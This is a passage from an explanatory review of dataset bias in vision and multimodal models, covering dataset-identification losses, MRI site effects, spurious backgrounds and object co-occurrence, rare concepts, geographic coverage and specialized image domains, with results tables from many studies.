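Torralba and Efros measured how well programs found cars and people, so a drop in score meant more mistakes at a useful task. A higher MoCo v3 loss means that a network is worse at matching altered copies of a photograph, but the network may still recognize the objects in those photographs well. The loss also has no fixed relationship to accuracy, so a gap of 0.985 can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

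The size of the gap also depends heavily on the training method. Liu and He repeated the experiment with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. When evaluated on LAION, models trained on YFCC had a higher loss than models trained on LAION, by 55% with MoCo v3 but only 6% with a masked autoencoder (0.332 versus 0.314). On DataComp, the autoencoders trained on LAION, on the mixture and on DataComp itself had the same loss to three decimals.

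Some images are also easier to reconstruct. The YFCC autoencoder had a lower loss on DataComp (0.320) than on new images from YFCC (0.419), perhaps because plain backgrounds are easy to fill in. Therefore, only comparisons between models on the same test dataset are informative.

Processing traces could also affect the losses. Two copies of one photograph share its original compression and sharpness, which may help a network match them, and these cues may work better on the dataset where the network learned them. The experiment did not test this. The losses are good evidence that the choice of training dataset affects what a network learns, but much weaker evidence that the network will make more mistakes in practice.

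### Why a mixture can be best on average and still dilute robustness

The mixture has the lowest average loss, 1.871, and Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that CLIP models trained on a mix of two sources had robustness between that of models trained on each source alone.

The two results are consistent, because Liu and He's mixture is also diluted when compared with the best source for each test. On each of the six datasets, it does worse than the model trained on that dataset. It comes second on four of them and third on DataComp and LAION, where the model trained on the other of those two also beats it. The mixture wins on average because every model trained on a single dataset does badly on at least one of the six.

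The tests also differ in whether the test data came from the training sources. One-sixth of the mixture came from each test dataset, so the model trained on it was never tested on an unfamiliar source. Nguyen and colleagues used the ImageNet shift test sets, which were not among their training sources. The mixture-trained model's lead over the one trained on CC alone is also small, at 0.041. A more demanding experiment would train on five of the datasets and test on the sixth.

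### What brain scans add

Researchers have run tests of that kind on brain scans, which also have recognizable sources. In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) played Name That Dataset with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies. Their classifier used only measurements of brain volume and thickness and named the right study 71.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% by chance. The studies recruited different groups, such as children or patients with dementia, and a classifier given only age and sex was right 37.9% of the time. Scanners, scan settings and other differences between the studies presumably account for much of the rest.

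In this case, reducing the differences between sources improved transfer. Wachinger and colleagues used ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts the average and spread of each measurement at each scanning site. A version that preserved the effects of age and sex lowered the accuracy of dataset classification from 69% to 50%, using brain volumes alone. They also trained a model to predict people's ages on 16 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Its errors were significantly smaller after ComBat. (The method needs scans from the new sites too, since it has to estimate their averages.)

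Similarity between sources can also help researchers choose training data. In *Detect, Quantify, and Incorporate Dataset Bias* (Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and Rieckmann, 2018), models predicted autism more accurately at a new site when they had trained mostly on data from similar sites rather than on a random selection. The researchers measured similarity both by comparing brain measurements and by testing how well a model that predicted age at one site worked at the other. The measure based on age prediction, which is itself a test of transfer, gave better results.

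Other MRI results come closer to the watermark case. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank scans to 12 × 12 × 12 points and could still identify the scanning site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet a model that outlines brain structures, with its final stages trained on scans from only two sites, worked well at four others, where its overlap with the reference outlines was 0.84 out of 1. The reference outlines came from software designed to tolerate differences between scanners, which may have helped.

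When Rahbar removed the site signal from every stage of the network, the overlap score fell to 0.18, while removing the same number of random directions from the features left it at 0.83. The network evidently used some of the same features to represent both the site and the anatomy.

*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of separability with transfer. The study trained linear probes on the features of frozen networks, using 4,167 scans from 17 datasets. One probe predicted the dataset, and another predicted the type of scan, a setting that determines which tissues look bright. The right-hand column shows how well the second probe did on a dataset left out of its training.

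| Network | Names the dataset | Names the scan type, same dataset | Names the scan type, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO, trained on scans of many organs | 95% | 97% | 72% |
| SAM-Med3D, trained on scans of many organs | 94% | 93% | 69% |
| BrainFM, trained on brain scans | 93% | 93% | 55% |
| BrainIAC, trained on brain scans | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| DenseNet-121, untrained | 94% | 93% | 49% |
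| 3DINO, untrained | 79% | 86% | 50% |

All the networks lose a lot of accuracy on new datasets, but a network's ability to tell datasets apart does not predict how much accuracy it loses. The trained 3DINO is the best at both telling datasets apart and transferring to new ones, while its untrained version is the worst at telling them apart and also transfers poorly.

Luu and Tuchinov trace the failures to how the features represent scan types. The direction in which the features of two scan types differ can change from one dataset to another. When it does, a linear probe trained on the first dataset puts the boundary in the wrong place in the second. Transfer was better when these directions agreed more closely between datasets (a rank correlation of 0.60). Agreement was not sufficient, since BrainIAC's directions agreed well but its features for different scan types were too close together.

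This also explains why removing the dataset signal did not help. Luu and Tuchinov tried four removal methods on eight sets of features. None of the 32 combinations was significantly better at recognizing scan types on new datasets, and seven were significantly worse. If scan types differ in their own way in each dataset, those differences are part of the dataset signal, so removing the signal removes them too.

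Wachinger and colleagues' success with ComBat is compatible with this. Correcting for each site's average works if a site shifts all its measurements in the same way, for example by making every brain appear slightly larger. Luu and Tuchinov found some support for this when they predicted sex instead of scan type. For a set of simple image statistics, where such a shift was part of the problem, aligning the datasets raised accuracy on new ones from 51% to 65%. Whether removing a dataset's signature improves transfer therefore depends on how the datasets differ, and a dataset classifier's accuracy does not measure that.

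## Which biases remain in models trained on web-scale data

If every web dataset shows polar bears mostly on snow, comparing the datasets won't reveal this bias, but a model trained on any of them may learn to rely on snow to recognize the bears. To find such gaps in coverage, researchers need test images that break a pattern they suspect the whole web shares. They have tested models on images with misleading backgrounds, unusual combinations of objects, rare concepts, and underrepresented parts of the world, as well as specialized images such as microscope slides.

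### Spurious correlations and the worst group

To test for spurious correlations, researchers sort the test images into groups by their correct label and their misleading features, and report worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (share of images in g classified correctly)

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured this for 194 public CLIP-style models, all used zero-shot, with two tests. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model classifies a person's hair as blond or not, and gender is the misleading feature. Models usually do worst on blond men. In UrbanCars, the model classifies a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each car is pasted onto an urban or rural background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so the background,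 the object or both can mislead the model.

The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means that larger models, or models with more training data, always score higher, and 0 means no relationship.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were erratic, with the larger model scoring higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. Four models trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on UrbanCars, in order of increasing size. Size therefore seems to have no consistent effect on this test,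 rather than a harmful one. The correlation of 0.05 also rose to 0.19 when they used a larger set of prompts.

On UrbanCars, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when the background and the object both fitted the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. One possible reason size helps so little is that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

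In UrbanCars, models choose between two answers, so random guessing would score about 50% in every group. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs averaged 48.7% in their worst group. The background may not explain every low score, because a model that tends to label any car a country car would also do badly on some group of city cars.

The evidence that data helps is also somewhat weaker than it appears. The correlation with the amount of data includes models trained on only 13 million pairs, which barely work, scoring 3.8% on ImageNet. Sarridis and colleagues also report that curated data improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25%. That figure is the approximate gap in percentage points on UrbanCars between models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B (78.7%) and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%), which they describe as unfiltered.

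They attribute the whole gap to curation, but DFNDR-2B also adds training signals to its filtered pairs. Models trained on DFN-2B, which has the filtering without those signals, averaged 62.8%. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered pool of the same size both averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, however, training on DataComp-1B gave 81.1%, against 52.7% for the unfiltered pool. Curation can help, but a filter that removes one spurious correlation may leave another.

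The best models do much better than average. One SigLIP model has a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Someone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would instead pick the largest SigLIP 2 model, which scores 2 points higher on ImageNet but has a worst-group accuracy of only 73.6% on UrbanCars.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

UrbanCars images are artificial, so a low score could partly reflect how strange they look. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test with about 13,000 real photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They collected pictures from iNaturalist, discarded unclear ones, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared the background on which a small CLIP model did best with the one on which it did worst. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow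 but 70.9% of those on grass.

Other models also lost accuracy on the harder backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
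| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L classifier | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Here larger models and models trained on filtered data did lose less, but more data alone made little difference. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the ViT-L/14's drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points, and OpenAI's smaller dataset gave a slightly smaller drop than either.

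Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. But they used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds, much as a ResNet-50 was used to choose the images in ImageNet-A, so the test is biased against CLIP. It shows that CLIP models have weaknesses in common that ImageNet classifiers have to a lesser degree, but it can't show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general. *From What to How* (2025) offers evidence in CLIP's favor.

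*From What to How* reports that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to a broad set of spurious correlations, including 50 already known from ImageNet, and that larger CLIP models were more robust than smaller ones.

It is also unclear how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from the backgrounds, because photographs of polar bears on grass may also differ from those on snow in pose, distance or lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. Two strong models, one trained on DataComp and the other on DFN-5B, still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points, nearly the same as with the surroundings included.

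Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They hid one region of an image at a time from CLIP's image encoder and measured how much the match with the predicted class weakened. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly outside the animal. Only about 7% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal were background-driven by this measure, with similar shares for easier and harder backgrounds. Far more were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The measure could miss some influence of the background, which can change a prediction from one similar species to another even when the important regions are mostly on the animal.

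Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which changes the background while trying to keep the object the same. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The share of background-driven mistakes rose to 15.6%, and it roughly doubled again when the object took up less of the picture. The editing model may have altered some objects or left visible flaws, so the background may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

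Among 18 CLIP-style models, accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 65.2% for a much larger model trained on DFN-5B. Agarwal and colleagues credit curated data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but the effect in their results is small. Backgrounds drove 15.7% of mistakes in ViT-L/14 models trained on DataComp, compared with 16.9% in those trained on LAION-2B and 17.1% in those trained on OpenAI's data.

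Removing the background is not a general remedy either. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) blacked out the regions they took to be background and kept only half of the image patches, prioritizing those on the object. Worst-group accuracy rose by 82.5% in relative terms on UrbanCars but fell by 70% on ImageNet-9, another test of backgrounds. They explain the gains by reporting that background patches match the class name better than the object does. This is partly circular, because on tests like UrbanCars their method defines the object as whichever region matches the class name less well.

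### Objects without their usual neighbors

Other objects in a picture can mislead a model as much as the background can. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested this with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labeled kinds of object. They measured how strongly two kinds of object, i and j, go together by normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / (−log p(i, j))

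Here p(i) is the share of images that contain object i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both objects. Suppose toasters and microwaves each appear in 1% of images and appear together in 0.1%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so the numerator is log 10. The denominator is log 1,000, which gives an NPMI of 1/3. An NPMI of zero means the objects appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they appear together less often than that.

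Gairola and colleagues compared two sets of photographs for each kind of object, one showing it with things it typically appears with and the other with things it typically doesn't. A dog might appear with a frisbee in the first set and a spoon in the second.

| Model | Gap between typical and atypical |
|---|---|
| Co-DINO, a specialist object detector (smaller version) | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO (larger version) | 5.4 |
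| Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 8.6 |
| CLIP, 400 million pairs | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 11.0 |

All five model families tested showed the bias, including a multimodal language model. Accuracy was measured differently across the families, so the sizes of their gaps are not directly comparable. CLIP and OpenCLIP share a measure and a network design, and the one trained on five times as much data has the wider gap. This shows that a much larger web dataset can fail to reduce the bias, but not that more data makes it worse, because this is a single pair of models whose data also differs in source and filtering. Larger networks generally narrowed the gap without closing it.

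COCO contains no photographs of some combinations of objects, such as a toaster and a giraffe, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 artificial scenes. A DINOv3 model fine-tuned on COCO scored 92.0% on objects shown alone in unusual settings, 88.6% on objects with four typical partners, and 48.0% on objects with four atypical partners. Badly drawn objects probably don't explain the drop, because people could recognize the objects in an early version of the test. They named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of those where its partners never appear with it in COCO, while the model scored 98% and 67%.

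Changing the training data helped considerably. Gairola and colleagues pasted cut-out objects into the training photographs, favoring combinations that are rare in COCO, and added some generated scenes. The average gap on the artificial test fell from 22.2 points to slightly below zero, while the gap on real photographs fell only from 5.5 to 3.9. Pasting objects without favoring rare combinations achieved nearly all of these reductions, so most of the benefit seems to come from breaking up the usual combinations, whether or not the new ones are rare. They did not try the method in CLIP's pretraining, where it would have to work on billions of captioned images.

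### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can also rely too heavily on what things usually look like. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on altered pictures of well-known things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17.05%.

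| What changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| An extra leg on an animal | 2.1 |
| A row or column of a game board | 2.3 |
| Part of a car or shoe logo | 6.1 |
| A star or stripe on a flag | 9.3 |
| One cell of a patterned grid | 22.4 |
| A piece on a chessboard | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions, original and altered (yes-or-no questions) | 50.9 |

About three-quarters of the answers matched the usual fact, such as four legs for a dog. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1%, presumably because it removed some cues to what the object normally looks like. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

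The image encoders were not the main obstacle, at least for animals. A linear probe on such encoders was 95.3% accurate on the leg-counting task, so the features contained information about the extra leg even though the complete models failed to report it. Vo and colleagues suspect that the language model overrides the visual evidence with facts learned from text. If so, collecting more varied photographs would fix only part of the problem.

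Larger versions tended to do worse in the two open model families tested. Models trained specifically to count scored 36.0% on average. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar mistakes. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores describe the models of 2025, not those of late 2026.

### Rare concepts

A model may also fail on an object because it has seen too few examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often concepts appear in the training data with how well models handle them. It covers CLIP models trained on four datasets, from 3 million to 400 million pairs, and 17 classification tests, as well as image search and image generation. A concept counted as present only if it appeared in both the image and its caption. Zero-shot performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this count, n:

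accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Each tenfold increase in a concept's examples adds about b percentage points of accuracy. If b is 10 and a concept with 1,000 examples has 40% accuracy, a concept with 10,000 examples would have about 50%.

| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
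| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

Now suppose researchers make the whole dataset ten times larger without changing its mix. Every concept gains 10 points, so the rare concept rises from 40% to 50% and the common one from 70% to 80%. The gap stays at 30 points, and it shrinks only when the common concept approaches 100% and has little left to gain. Adding 9,000 pictures of the rare concept would give it the same 10 points with a tiny fraction of the new images.

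On this account, adding more web data is a very inefficient way to improve performance on rare concepts, and targeted collection should work much better. However, the relationship between frequency and performance is a correlation, and common things may also be easier to recognize for other reasons. It is also an average trend, so some rare concepts will do better than their counts suggest. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP depends less on class size than ordinary classifiers do, which is compatible with this account because a weaker dependence can still be strong.

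### Geography

Places that people rarely photograph or describe in English are, in effect, rare concepts. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs, far more than LAION or DataComp contains. At that scale, performance had nearly stopped improving on common Western-oriented tests but was still improving on tests of cultural diversity and of less widely used languages. The logarithmic relationship would predict this if performance on common concepts were close to its ceiling.

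The models all trained on 100 billion examples in total, but from datasets of 1, 10 or 100 billion different pairs, so the smaller datasets involved more repetition. One test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world at many levels of income. Given ten labeled examples per place, the largest model had to identify where the photographs came from. Its error rate fell from 64.6% with 1 billion different pairs to 59.1% with 10 billion and 53.7% with 100 billion.

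On the separate task of recognizing the objects in those homes, the smallest model's error rate barely changed, from 52.0% to 51.6%. On GeoDE, another geographically varied set of everyday objects, its error rate rose slightly, from 7.8% to 8.7%, while on landmarks it fell from 65.0% to 59.4%. The small model evidently learned more about particular places from the more varied data but got no better at recognizing ordinary objects in poorer homes.

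Curation helped on some tests of spurious correlations, but it can make geographic coverage worse. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP, which usually raises scores on standard tests, can reduce the cultural diversity of the data. Nguyen similarly warns in a dissertation that aggressive filters discard images with non-English captions.

In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to curate image-text pairs from the worldwide web and trained new CLIP models on them from scratch. The original CLIP had relied on English pairs, while Meta (2025) puts the non-English share of the web at about 60%. *Meta CLIP 2* describes two obstacles to using the non-English data. No method existed for curating it, and earlier multilingual models did worse in English than English-only ones.

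Models trained on worldwide data can do well on standard tests. In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison of 194 models, the largest worldwide model scored 83.0% on ImageNet, close to the best result. But its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 31.2%, while a smaller worldwide model reached 76.8%. Wider geographic coverage evidently does not protect against misleading backgrounds.

### Satellite, wildlife and medical images

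Some kinds of images are scarce across the web. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on four of them: microscope images of proteins in cells, photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, satellite images, and chest X-rays. In most cases, they froze the model and trained only a small classifier on its features. They also adapted DINOv3 by continuing its self-supervised training on images from each field, without task labels.

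Higher is better on all four measures, but scores cannot be compared across columns. The satellite score is worst-group accuracy. For X-rays, a score of 50 is chance level.

| Model | Microscope | Wildlife | Satellite | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the field's labeled images | 44.7 | 10.1 | 24.3 | 76.8 |
| SigLIP 2, frozen | 38.0 | 11.3 | 30.0 | 71.5 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 42.2 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 75.9 |
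| DINOv3, adapted to the field's images | 60.0 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 81.1 |
| The same, also using metadata | 61.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 81.7 |

Pretraining on general images helped a lot with wildlife and satellite images. The wildlife result makes sense because the web is full of animal photographs. The frozen features did slightly worse on microscope images and X-rays than a network trained without web images. Adapting DINOv3 added 18 points on microscope images but nothing on wildlife, so extra coverage helped most where the original training was least useful.

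SigLIP 2 was trained on billions of captioned images, yet with its weights frozen it scored lower than DINOv3 on all four tests. Training on a large web collection therefore does not guarantee useful features for specialized work. Captions may do little to help a model learn fine differences between cells or between animals seen at night, though these experiments did not test that explanation.

The metadata in the last row consists of facts that scientists already record, such as where a satellite took an image or which antibody stained a cell. For satellite images, Gardès and colleagues trained the model to represent the region and ignore the year, which raised worst-group accuracy from 48.4% to 53.3%. Using the task's own labels instead of metadata gave almost no improvement. The gain also depended on which metadata they used. When they encouraged the model to represent all 13 available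 facts, accuracy was again 48.4%.

Pretraining remained useful even after adaptation. On a lower-resolution version of the microscope test, a model adapted from DINOv3 scored 54.7, compared with 51.4 for one trained from scratch. The adapted model's protein groupings also matched the known groups more closely on OpenCell, a microscope dataset from another project (58.8, up from 46.6, where 100 is a perfect match). It had therefore learned something about cells that applied to both datasets, not only the peculiarities of the first.
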